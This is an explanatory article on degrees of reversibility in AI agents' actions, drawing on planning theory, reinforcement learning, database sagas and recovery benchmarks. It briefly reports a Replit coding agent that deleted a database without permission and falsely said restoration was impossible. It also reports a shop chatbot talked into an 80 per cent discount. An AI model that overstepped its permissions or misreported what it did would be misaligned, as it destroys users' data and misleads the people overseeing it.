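# Degrees of reversibility in the actions of AI agents

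## What does it mean to undo something an AI agent has done?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use software tools to run code, change database records, make payments or send messages, often over many steps and with little supervision. People can undo some of these actions but not others, and an action's reversibility is the degree to which they can undo it. Anyone deciding how much an agent may do without human approval has to consider reversibility. People who say "we can always undo it" may mean that a way to undo the action exists, that undoing it takes little effort or money, or that somebody will undo it before anyone gets hurt.

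### Agents, tool calls, principals and states

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a serviceable one: an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that produces text and cannot change anything outside the conversation on its own. Developers connect the model to other programs and services, which carry out requests that it writes in a form they accept. Each request is known as a tool call, such as "Set the price of item 2207 to 43.20" or "send this message to this address". Most studies count actions in tool calls, which are easy to log, but a call seen alone gives little idea of what came before or after it.

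The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf and with whose authority the agent acts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, separates principals, whose instructions the model should heed, from third parties, whose interests count but who give no orders. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) judge whether an action is reversible by what the principal already has the authority and the means to put back. For example, a shop can change its own price list but cannot take money from a customer's bank account. Downes, in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority also holds a retailer responsible when its AI agent breaks consumer law, even if another company designed the agent, and expects the retailer to act quickly once it spots mistakes.

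A state is how things stand at a given moment, including the price in the database, the messages in people's inboxes, the money in their accounts and what they believe. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides it into the agent's context, meaning the text the model is working from, and the state of the world outside. Cutting back the context is always possible, but it doesn't change the world outside, so a shop that wipes its agent's working notes still has the wrong price on its website.

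### One wrong price, three senses of "reversible"

Suppose an agent in an online shop's order system has to take 10 per cent off a £480 coffee machine. At 9.40 on a Monday it makes a single tool call, which sets the price to £43.20 instead of £432. At 10.00 the shop's mailing program, which reads prices from the same field, emails the week's offers to 6,000 customers. By half past twelve, 85 people have ordered the machine. One of them has posted the offer on a bargain-hunting forum, and another has sold her old machine to a neighbour.

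An action is *reversible in principle* if some sequence of available steps would restore the earlier state, however expensive or slow those steps are. The price change is easily reversible because someone can type 480 back into the field. This restores the old price of £480, not the £432 the shop wanted, so correcting the agent's work is a separate job. The orders may also be reversible, if every buyer agrees to give up the machine for a refund. The shop has no way to undo 6,000 people having read an email, so that effect is not reversible in principle.

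An action is *reversible at acceptable cost* if someone can reach the earlier state, or an accepted equivalent, at a bounded cost that those who bear it would accept. Refunds require staff time and payment fees, and the shop may want to add a goodwill voucher. Customers also bear some of the cost. The woman who sold her old coffee machine gets £43.20 back but is left without a machine.

In the third sense, *reversed before harm*, someone undoes the action before its effects have damaged anyone. The shop had twenty minutes to do this between the price change and the mailing (assuming nobody was browsing the product page), but nobody did. Unlike the other two senses, which concern what people are able to do, this one concerns whether they did it in time. That depends on who was watching that morning and how fast they acted, so nobody can determine it by examining the tool alone.

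Ordinary pricing errors, made without AI agents, show that undoing an action can mean different things. A company can correct a price on its website, but what else it would have to undo depends on what has happened by then. SlashGear's *Retailer Accidentally Sells iPads For Dollars, Begs Customers For Returns* describes several cases. In 2017 the retailer Anthropologie listed an $8,000 couch at $0, found the mistake and cancelled all the orders. In November 2025 the Italian retailer MediaWorld sold iPads worth $1,012 for $17 and noticed only 11 days later, after customers had collected them from its shops. It asked buyers to return them for a refund plus $23 off a future purchase, or to pay about $821 and keep them. In 2010 a website belonging to the clothing retailer Zappos capped every price at $49.95 for six hours. Zappos lost over $1.6 million and let the sales stand, presumably because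 recovering the goods would have hurt it more in other ways.

### From the action to the completed reversal

Five moments matter in any such story. In the coffee shop they fall as follows:

1. **Action.** At 9.40 the agent's tool call changes the price.
2. **First effect on a person.** At 10.03 a customer opens the email and believes it.
3. **Detection.** At 12.30 an employee wonders why the coffee machine is selling so well.
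4. **Decision to reverse.** At 13.10 a manager decides to reset the price, cancel the orders and write to the customers.
5. **Completed reversal.** The price is back at 13.11. The last refund arrives on Thursday.

The order of these events can vary. If the employee had looked at 9.45, detection would have come before the first effect on a person, and with a quick decision the reversal might have too. The first effect marks the point after which someone outside the shop may act on the wrong price, so the outcome no longer depends only on what the shop does. It isn't necessarily a harm, since the customer at 10.03 is delighted. Interim harm is the damage done between the action and the completed reversal. Unrecovered loss is what remains lost after the best available recovery, including the interim harm and the cost of recovery.

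Calling an undo "completed" requires specifying what was undone. The price field was back to its earlier value in a minute, the refunds took three days, and the forum post may stay up for years. A log entry reading "reverted 13.11" is true only of the price field.

Delay can occur in any of the gaps. At MediaWorld it came before detection. In July 2025 it could have come afterwards, when Replit's AI coding tool deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Saved checkpoints eventually brought the data back, but as a Replit spokesperson explained in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), the agent had falsely reported that restoration was impossible. Lemkin knew about the deletion and a remedy existed, so the obstacle was the false information from the agent that had done the damage.

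Undoing an agent's action can also depend on other people. Banks can void fraudulent transactions and social media companies can take down posts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats both as existing models for undoing what agents do, but cautions that whoever has to carry out the undoing may resist it. An executive at Rubrik, a security company that sells a tool for rolling back agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

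### Restoration and compensation

The manager's plan at 13.10 groups together two kinds of remedy. Resetting the price field is restoration, a return to the exact earlier state. Refunding a customer is compensation, a further action that reaches an acceptable state without restoring the earlier one. Zhai and colleagues' examples of restoration are deleting a newly created file and unsetting a flag, which cancel the original action exactly. Their examples of compensation are sending a correction after a mistaken email, which leaves the recipient with two emails, and cancelling a booking, which leaves the traveller paying a fee.

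Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The principal must be able to write it back without anyone else's intervention. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. At 9.50 the coffee shop met all three conditions, if its system kept a price history. By 10.03 it no longer met the third, and better backups would not have helped.

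The condition about other people's intervention can fail just as badly. According to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, a British shop owner wrote that a customer had talked his AI chat assistant into an 80 per cent discount and then placed an order of more than £8,000. When the owner tried to cancel, the customer refused and threatened to sue. The story rests on a single Reddit post, so it is weak evidence that this happened as told, but it illustrates how an order that can be cancelled in a database with one command may still need the buyer's agreement to be undone.

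Restoring an earlier state can do more damage than compensating for the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi point out that putting back a saved copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. If the coffee shop restored its order system from Sunday night's backup, it would recover the right price but lose every valid order placed that morning. A refund and an apology would be a less exact remedy, but they would leave those orders intact.

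Software can easily confuse the two kinds of remedy, because an "undo" button looks the same whichever one it triggers. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a design for agents that operate ordinary screen interfaces, in which the rollback dialog marks the effects that the system cannot compensate for automatically. This is meant to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly advises designers to describe undo by its consequences as well as by the command. Reverting a local file does not retract a release that other people have already downloaded, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has copied.

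### Severity, probability of error and permission

Severity is how much harm an action does, which is separate from whether it can be reversed. Suppose the shop's agent takes the checkout offline on the busiest afternoon of the year. One command brings it back, but the shop has lost the afternoon's sales, so the action is reversible and severe. If the agent instead sends a customer a thank-you note with her name misspelt, the note can't be unsent, but it does little harm.

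In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That share would presumably include the misspelt thank-you note but not the checkout failure, so it is a poor guide to harm and could overstate or understate it. Claude also made the classifications, judging each call on its own with limited information about the surrounding system. Judged that way, the coffee machine's price change would probably look reversible too, because it changes a single field and another program sends the mailing twenty minutes later.

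Anthropic's constitution for Claude counts reversibility as part of how severe a harm is. This makes sense for a model deciding whether to act, since a permanent loss is worse than a temporary one of the same size. It is less useful for deciding what safeguards to build, because a severe action calls for fast detection if people can quickly undo it, but a check beforehand if they can't.

A company can rate severity and reversibility separately and still combine them into a single scale. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos rated each type of request to its IT helpdesk for severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review it. Dayos then sorted the requests into three tiers. The agent handles low-severity, fully reversible requests (60 per cent) without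 an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for a middle group (30 per cent), and does not touch those with high severity and limited reversibility (10 per cent). The checkout failure, which is severe but fully reversible, does not clearly fit any of these tiers.

The probability of an error is separate from its reversibility. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that affect the impact of a failure, and the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task among those that affect likelihood. An agent that misprices one item in 100,000 will cause the shop trouble less often than a less accurate one, but when it does wrongly write £43.20, the shop has the same emails to answer.

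Permission doesn't determine whether an action can be undone. The shop had authorised its agent to change prices and its mailing program to send offers, so every step was allowed, yet some of the effects are permanent. In the Replit case, the agent had no permission to delete the database, but the data was recovered.

### Low stakes

The choice between the senses matters most for a particular argument in AI safety. A setting is low-stakes if very little depends on any small number of the system's decisions. The argument is that an AI system can make mistakes in such a setting and still be safe enough, because people see the bad decisions and developers retrain the system on them before much damage adds up. Reversibility seems to help make a setting low-stakes, since one wrong price hardly matters if the shop can restore the right one. But damage can still add up because the agent keeps working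 until it is retrained. If it sets a thousand prices a day and its developers retrain it once a month, it sets about thirty thousand prices between retrainings. The shop could reset all of them, but customers could still have bought at, forwarded or planned around any price that nobody reset in time.

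## When is an action reversible in principle?

The most precise definitions of reversibility come from automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. Planning researchers study undoing because a reversible action can't make a program's goal unreachable. Their basic definitions leave out the resources and time needed to undo an action, so they correspond to "reversible in principle".

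### One undo for every case

In a planning model, a state assigns a value to every variable, such as an order's status or a product's price. An action has preconditions, which determine when an agent can take it, and effects, which are the values it changes. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026), restate the standard definitions:

- An action is *reversible* in a state if, once the agent has taken it there, some sequence of available actions leads back to exactly that state.
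- It is *uniformly reversible* over a set of states if the same sequence leads back from every state in the set where the agent can take the action.
- It is *universally* reversible, or universally uniformly reversible, if the set contains all possible states.

Let $a[s]$ be the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi$ be a sequence of further actions. The action is reversible in $s$ if there is some $\pi$ for which $\pi[a[s]] = s$. Uniform reversibility requires the same $\pi$ for every $s$, whereas plain reversibility allows $\pi$ to depend on $s$.

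Suppose an order in the coffee shop's system can be "pending", "on hold" or "shipped", and an agent's tool call sets it to "shipped" whatever it was before. Nobody has packed anything yet, so only the record has changed. The call is reversible whether the order was pending or on hold, because the order can be set back to its earlier status. But the two orders look identical once they both read "shipped", so no single undo works for both. An undo button that always wrote "pending" would release an order that somebody had stopped for a fraud check.

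Med, Chrpa and colleagues, in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (2024), prove that if an action changes a variable its precondition does not mention, several earlier states lead to the same state, and no single undo can guarantee a return to the right one. Morak and colleagues state that, when outcomes are certain, one sequence can undo an action from every starting state only if the action and every step of the undo involve no facts beyond those the action's precondition fixes.

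A developer can therefore repair the shipping call in two ways. They can split it into "ship a pending order" and "ship an order on hold", each with its own fixed undo, or they can record the old status in a log before overwriting it, so that "put back the recorded value" works in both cases. The log entry also changes the shop's state, so the shop has to exclude the log when it compares the states before and after. The wrong coffee machine price has the same structure, since the tool call would have written £43.20 over any price.

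Checking reversibility by computer is hard even with a perfect model. Morak and colleagues show that no algorithm can settle every case if the starting states may be defined by any condition expressible in first-order logic. With a fixed set of objects, an algorithm exists, but the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the description. For a real shop, the bigger obstacle is probably that nobody has written a complete model of it.

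### When the undo might not work

Actions can have several possible outcomes, and so can the steps meant to undo them. Med and colleagues give the example of airing a room by opening a door and a window. Closing the window in a draught may break it, and no action in the example can repair it. Airing the room is *weakly reversible*, because after every outcome there is a route back that may succeed. A *strongly reversible* action must have a route back that is guaranteed to succeed eventually. If the model includes a safe way to close the window once the door is shut, airing a room that started with both shut becomes strongly reversible, because someone can shut the door first and then the window.

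The guarantee depends on fairness, the assumption that a possible outcome will eventually occur if the agent keeps trying. After tossing a coin, for example, someone can keep tossing it until it shows the side that was up at the start, but they have to know which side that was. Nothing limits the number of tosses, which is one reason *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds a budget to both notions.

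People who point out that a way back exists have often shown only weak reversibility. The 85 coffee machine orders are an example. Reversing them requires the buyers' agreement, and fairness is a poor assumption about buyers, because a buyer may keep refusing to return the machine no matter how many times they are asked.

Med and colleagues also tested their methods on 20 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and scheduling lifts. On average, about 33 per cent of actions were irreversible from every state, about 35 per cent had a single undo that at least might work from every state, and the methods could not classify the rest. Nearly all the actions with a possible undo also had a guaranteed one. These problems are closer to puzzles than to office software, so we can't apply the percentages to agents' tool calls.

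### Reversibility in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success. Researchers in this field became interested in reversibility because someone has to put a robot and its surroundings back in place after every attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot learn to do this itself. They trained two policies (learned rules for choosing actions). The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return to a typical starting position.

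The reset policy also serves as a safety check. As it learns, it estimates how well a reset would go after any given action. In the simplest version, this estimate is the probability that the reset succeeds. Before the forward policy acts, the program looks up the estimate for the proposed action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and switches to the reset policy. A human intervenes only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

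All the tasks were simulated. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. A robot arm pushing a puck learned somewhat more slowly than with the usual method but reached the same reward with half the manual resets. A running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended up with a higher reward.

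In planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions leads back to the earlier state. Eysenbach and colleagues use a different test. They acknowledge that they cannot easily tell whether any possible policy could reset from a given state, so they treat repeated failure as a sign that none can. Their test therefore partly measures the robot's skill. Although a successful reset proves that a way back exists, the robot may fail only because it hasn't learned one yet.

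Always aiming for the starting state causes two other problems, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out to fix. They begin by defining how reachable state $y$ is from state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes longer routes count for less. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, length doesn't matter and $R$ is the best available chance of ever arriving.

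An obvious penalty for side effects is $1 - R$, measured from the current state back to the old one. But this reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase has nothing more to lose by breaking ninety-nine others. Relative reachability counts lost possibilities instead:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

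The current state is $s_t$, and the baseline state is $s'_t$. For each of the $|S|$ possible states, the formula measures how much harder that state is to reach from $s_t$ than from $s'_t$. It counts improvements as zero and averages the results over all states. The agent's reward is reduced by this average multiplied by a weight. With a suitable weight, breaking eggs is still worth it when the task is to make an omelette, but breaking a vase to save a few steps is not.

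With two vases, each intact or broken, and $\gamma_r$ set to 1, there are four possible states, and an agent can reach all of them while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. The second vase therefore adds only half as much penalty as the first, and if there were a hundred vases, breaking them all would give a penalty of just under 1. The penalty measures lost options and does not directly measure how much anyone cares about them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by their value to people, perhaps learned from human feedback.

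The other problem is the choice of baseline. In one of their test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is legitimate but irreversible. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt so that the customer could not eat it. The agents stopped interfering when the researchers instead compared the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step.

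These results come from tiny grid worlds. The exact calculation requires working out how reachable each state is from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not feasible in more complex environments.

Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, used the order of events to learn which changes are reversible, instead of calculating routes. An agent that has often seen a whole vase followed by a broken one, and never the other way round, can infer that breakage is irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes the resulting estimator as predicting whether a change from one state to another is more likely than its reverse. This requires no human labels, but how often a change happens is imperfect evidence of whether it can happen. For example, a shop's orders nearly always go from "pending" to "shipped". An estimator trained on its records might classify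 that change as irreversible, even though people could change the status back and have simply had no reason to.

Later researchers have applied the same idea with different methods. *When to Ask for Help* trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states so that a robot can call for human intervention. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method based on the order of events for looking only a fixed distance ahead and using one threshold everywhere. It instead uses a running estimate of whether the agent actually gets back, and adds an explicit rollback step. A newer test, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), proposes reversibility as an axis for measuring how learning without resets breaks down.

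### What the state includes

All these definitions compare an earlier state with a later one, so the result depends on which variables someone chose to include in the state. The coffee shop's wrong price is reversible if the state is only the price field, but not if it also includes what customers have read.

A partial description tends to make an agent's actions look more reversible than they are. Med and colleagues use a simplified model, with some variables removed, to prove that certain actions are irreversible. Removing variables removes obstacles, so if there is no way back in the simplified model, there is none in the full one either. But a way back in the simplified model may be blocked in the full one by something the simplification left out.

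Waghmare and Sufi had to draw this boundary for each system they tested. For files, they compared the contents byte by byte. For Git, which software developers use to record versions of their work, they compared the latest recorded version, the files, the changes waiting to be recorded and the markers of any unfinished merge, but not Git's internal history of past positions. For SQLite, a small database program, they compared tables and rows and ignored how the data was stored on disk. With a looser boundary, some of the failures they found would have counted as successes.

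### Recovery tests on files, Git, SQLite and browsers

The file tests in *Can You Undo It?* used four versions of a text file, which differed in character set and line endings. In each, an agent made an edit and the researchers then tried to undo it in three ways. They restored the whole saved file, restored it only if nobody had edited it since, or ran a three-way merge. A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only what the agent changed. Every result was the same for all four versions:

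| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | Nothing undone, colleague's edit kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's edit kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's edit lost | Nothing undone, colleague's edit kept | Nothing undone, colleague's edit kept |

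In another scenario, the system could not save a copy beforehand, and it withheld the agent's edit. That brought the total to 48 observations. "Nothing undone" in the table means the agent's mistake was still in the file, left for a person to deal with.

Waghmare and Sufi tested 16 scenarios in Git and SQLite, using six tools and two sample texts per scenario, and got the same results when they repeated all 32 trials. The standard command for undoing a Git commit (a recorded version) worked in both ordinary trials. When the agent had made the commit in the middle of a merge, the command restored the files but not the merge markers in both trials. These results illustrate the planners' point about uniform reversal in a real tool, since a command that reverses an action from one starting state can fail from another.

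A worse failure occurred when a contributor added a commit after the agent's. In both trials, a command meant to undo the agent's commit by stepping back one commit instead removed the contributor's commit from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk.

The SQLite results were similar. Deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, unless the table used automatic numbering, in which case SQLite left an empty internal table behind. If someone had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row too. The database matched its original state exactly whether or not someone had added a row, so a test that checked only for a return to that state would have counted both deletions as successful.

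Reversing a change to an existing row also requires a record of the earlier value. SQLite had already made the agent's update permanent by the time the tool replied, so its built-in rollback command could not undo it. A reverse update using the saved value worked, even when someone had since changed a different row. It acted only if the row still held the agent's value, so when someone had since changed that row, it left their change in place.

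Waghmare and Sufi tested a common accident, closing a browser tab that holds an unfinished draft. They ran 46 cases each in Chromium (the open-source basis of Google's Chrome) and Firefox, and 20 in Safari, and repeated them all. Reopening the closed tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Loading the page's address again did not recover it in any of the three. Neither method recovered text from a rich editor (one with formatting buttons) in any browser. If the page saved each keystroke in the browser's local storage, both methods recovered the full draft in all three browsers. So closing a tab can be reversible or irreversible depending on how the page's developer stored the text, which an agent may be unable to see. The difference between Safari and the others might not come from the browsers themselves, because the researchers operated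 Safari in a different way.

The experiments used synthetic files, databases and drafts, and the researchers chose the cases to probe particular claims about recovery. A result of four out of four means that one behaviour appeared in four variants of the same file, so it doesn't estimate how often colleagues lose work. Nobody wrote during the undo, which could happen in a live shared system. The study is a preprint by two people at one small company, who built the classification scheme they were testing and used AI assistance to implement and analyse the tests. Still, one clear case is enough to show that an undo can restore the earlier state perfectly and destroy somebody's work. Anyone with Git and SQLite can check the central results in an afternoon.

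### Is the earlier state the right target?

An action is reversible in principle as long as nobody else has changed anything since. Once they have, restoring the earlier state also undoes their changes. An agent makes this mistake when it repairs a document by restoring an old version and erases a paragraph someone added later. It makes the same mistake when it tries to avoid side effects by taking away a person's sushi before they can eat it. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test should check separately whether the mistaken effect is gone and whether later legitimate work has survived.

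A better target is the state that would now exist if the agent had not acted. This resembles the comparison that solved the sushi problem. A three-way merge comes close to this state when the edits are in separate paragraphs. Restoring the coffee shop's Sunday backup would miss the target because it would erase Monday's valid orders, which would have come in anyway.

This target has its own difficulty, because other people often act in response to what the agent did. If a colleague rewrites a sentence that the agent inserted, no program can look up what she would have written without it. That is why the merge stopped when both edits fell on the same line. The 85 orders are a harder case. Most would not exist if the price had been right, so under a literal reading of the target the shop would delete them, but the customers ordered in good faith. When later work doesn't depend on the agent's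 mistake, software can separate the two and keep the work. Otherwise, somebody has to decide what to keep, and the people who did the work will usually have a claim to be consulted.

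## When is an action reversible at acceptable cost?

An agent can often undo an action only by compensating for it, and compensation has its own cost. Database researchers worked out how to organise compensation in the 1980s, and designers of AI agents have since adopted their method.

### Sagas

A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. While it runs, the database usually locks the records involved so that no other program can use half-finished results. Locking works well for a bank transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but a transaction that lasts for hours or days, such as processing insurance claims, holds up shorter ones that need the same records. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, each with a compensating transaction that makes up for it. The database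 guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or the compensating transactions run to amend whatever part took effect.

An order in the coffee shop could be a saga of three steps:

1. Reserve a machine in the warehouse. To compensate, release it.
2. Charge the customer's card. To compensate, refund the money.
3. Book a courier. To compensate, cancel the booking.

If the courier booking fails, the system refunds the customer and then releases the machine. In general, if step $T_j$ fails, the system runs the compensating steps $C_{j-1}, \dots, C_1$, starting with the most recent. The failed step needs no compensation because it is an ordinary transaction, which leaves no changes when it fails. The reverse order matters when later steps rely on earlier ones. If the shop released the machine first, somebody else could buy it before the first customer was refunded. Microsoft's *Compensating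 Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, notes that the order does not always have to be the exact reverse and that some undo steps may run in parallel.

Sagas avoid long locks by letting other people see unfinished work. Each step takes permanent effect as soon as it finishes, even if the saga later fails. Suppose the reserved coffee machine was the last one in stock. Until the system releases it, the shop's website shows "sold out", and another customer may buy from a competitor. Releasing the machine corrects the stock count but doesn't bring that customer back.

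The strict alternative is to undo everything that relied on the cancelled step. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains how these cancellations can spread. If one transaction has read a value that another wrote, cancelling the writer means cancelling the reader too, along with anything that read the reader's results. A database cannot cancel a transaction that has already finished, so a strict system has to stop readers from finishing before the writer does, which brings back the waiting that sagas were meant to remove. A saga leaves the readers' work in place and compensates only for its own steps.

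Compensation can also go wrong. Microsoft advises letting the system resume a failed compensation where it stopped, and making each step idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. If the system sends the command "refund order 512" twice, the customer should still receive only one refund. arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page for software architects, describes a worse case, in which a card charge that the system had given up on goes through after the refund. It also advises against sending an email or paying out money early in a saga, because the system cannot retract either if a later step fails. The shop should therefore wait for the courier's confirmation before telling the customer that the machine is on its way.

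### Sagas for AI agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the method to groups of agents built on language models. In its main example, agents plan a trip on a $5,000 budget, then book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne, another hotel and a flight home. The compensating step for each booking is to cancel it. If a booking fails, the software checks a record of which bookings depend on which, cancels the affected ones and has the agents replan only that part of the trip.

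The software keeps a record outside the model because language models lose track of details during long tasks. The record contains booking references, cancellation deadlines and the reasons for each choice, so the software can cancel a booking many steps later, even if the agent that made it is no longer available. Chang and Geng describe the result of a failed task as a compensated return to the original state. In their example, though, the airline charges a cancellation fee, so the traveller ends up with less money than before.

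Their experiments from March 2025 tested planning more than undoing. In one of the four problems, a family has to serve Thanksgiving dinner by six, but the father's plane lands three hours late. When Claude 3.7 revised the plan on its own, it left the oven unattended and allowed half an hour for an hour's drive. Better record-keeping may well prevent such mistakes. But no airline or hotel had to accept a cancellation, so the experiments are weak evidence about how well compensation works. Much stronger models have also appeared since then.

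*Task-State Governance* includes a small test of recovery. Its prototype uses its log of completed actions to plan compensating actions, then carries them out by clicking and typing. It restored the protected earlier state in four of six trials. Two simpler agents using the same model did so in none of their eight trials, but they had no restore command, so the comparison mostly confirms that having one helps. Across the whole benchmark, the prototype took about 2.2 times as long as the simpler agent that acted without planning first, and about three times as long as the one that planned first.

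Tests like this may be scarce because recovery gets less attention than memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works relevant to agents that carry information from one task to the next, and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving this information than on governing or recovering it.

### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues use the saga's distinction between exact undoing and compensation to sort an agent's actions into four classes:

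| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Does not change the outside world | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action cancels it exactly | Creating a file |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Deleting the only copy of some data |

They use "idempotent" more narrowly than Microsoft does. Setting a price to £43.20 twice has the same effect as setting it once, so the command is idempotent in the usual sense, even though it changes the price.

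The word "prohibitive" makes the definition of irreversibility depend on a judgement about cost. Refunding 85 coffee machines might be routine for a large chain but ruinous for a shop with one employee, so the same tool call would be compensable for one and irreversible for the other.

Zhai and colleagues apply the classes to a user who changes their mind while an agent is working. The agent has to decide how far back to go, what to undo and how to continue. They define the adaptation cost of a revision as

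$$\text{adaptation cost} = C_{\text{comp}} + C_{\text{waste}},$$

where $C_{\text{comp}}$ is the cost of the undoing and compensating actions and $C_{\text{waste}}$ is the cost of the completed steps that the agent throws away. If a user moves a party outdoors after the agent has sent guests a proposal for an indoor dinner, the correction counts towards the first term and the abandoned proposal towards the second.

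Under the Irreversibility Cost Principle, the consequence of an earlier action that conflicts with new instructions depends on the action's type. An idempotent action costs nothing to undo, and a reversible one costs as much as its inverse, which is usually little. Once the agent has taken a compensable action, no algorithm can avoid the cost it imposes. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions.

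The principle follows directly from the definitions, as stated in the proof, and is not a discovery about how agents behave. The last case also goes slightly further than the definition allows. If an action is irreversible only because compensation is too expensive, someone who accepts the cost could still satisfy the new instructions. The principle is still useful advice for developers. A more capable model can't unsend an email, but a developer can add a cancellation command to a booking service or move the email to the end of the task.

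### The StreamBench experiments

Zhai and colleagues based a rollback procedure, the Revision Absorber, on these classes. It looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new instructions, undoes what it can from that action onwards, and makes a new plan. They prove that no other rollback point has a lower cost, provided that going back further never reduces the cost of undoing or the amount of wasted work.

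Tests of the procedure used StreamBench, a set of three simulated tasks (planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report) with 12 to 15 steps each. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, across five kinds of revision and four levels of the reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. A second language model scored how well each result followed the revised instructions, from 1 to 5.

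| Response to the revision | Quality | Wasted steps | Tokens used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the revision from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Carry on under the new instructions without undoing | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

The Absorber wasted 14.6 times fewer steps than a full restart, and the difference in quality was too small to be statistically reliable. But it didn't save computing, because it used about 17 per cent more tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes).

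The timing of the revisions also contributed a lot to the ratio of 14.6. Each revision arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action. The Absorber therefore rarely had more than one step to undo, while a restart discarded at least eight steps of research and drafting. Zhai and colleagues varied the timing in a separate experiment, using a scripted stand-in for the language model. When the revision came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the Absorber wasted 2.10 steps on average and the restart 7.67, a ratio of less than four.

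The benefit to quality depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the Absorber scored 2.07, compared with 2.48 for restarting and 2.08 for ignoring the revision. An agent that undoes the right step still has to make a good new plan, and the smaller model was apparently worse at that.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that all the tools in StreamBench were simulated. A simulated hotel accepts every cancellation its program allows, with no wait on the phone. StreamBench is therefore good evidence that an agent can avoid throwing away useful work when it backtracks, but it doesn't measure how much backtracking would cost a business.

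### Putting a price on reversal

Canonaco and colleagues, researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase, assign a cost to every action and ask whether an agent can return to its previous state within a budget. Under weak reversibility, a route back may succeed, and the budget covers the lowest-cost successful route from the outcome that is hardest to reverse. Under strong reversibility, a route back is guaranteed to succeed eventually, and the budget covers the highest cost that the return could incur.

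Their example is a shopping agent with an item in its cart. Returning a shipped item costs 10 units and every other action costs 1. After placing the order, the agent has to get back to the state where the item is in the cart. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and adds it to the cart, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the agent returns it instead of cancelling, which brings the total to 12. The weak budget is the higher total, 12, because the agent doesn't control how fast the seller ships.

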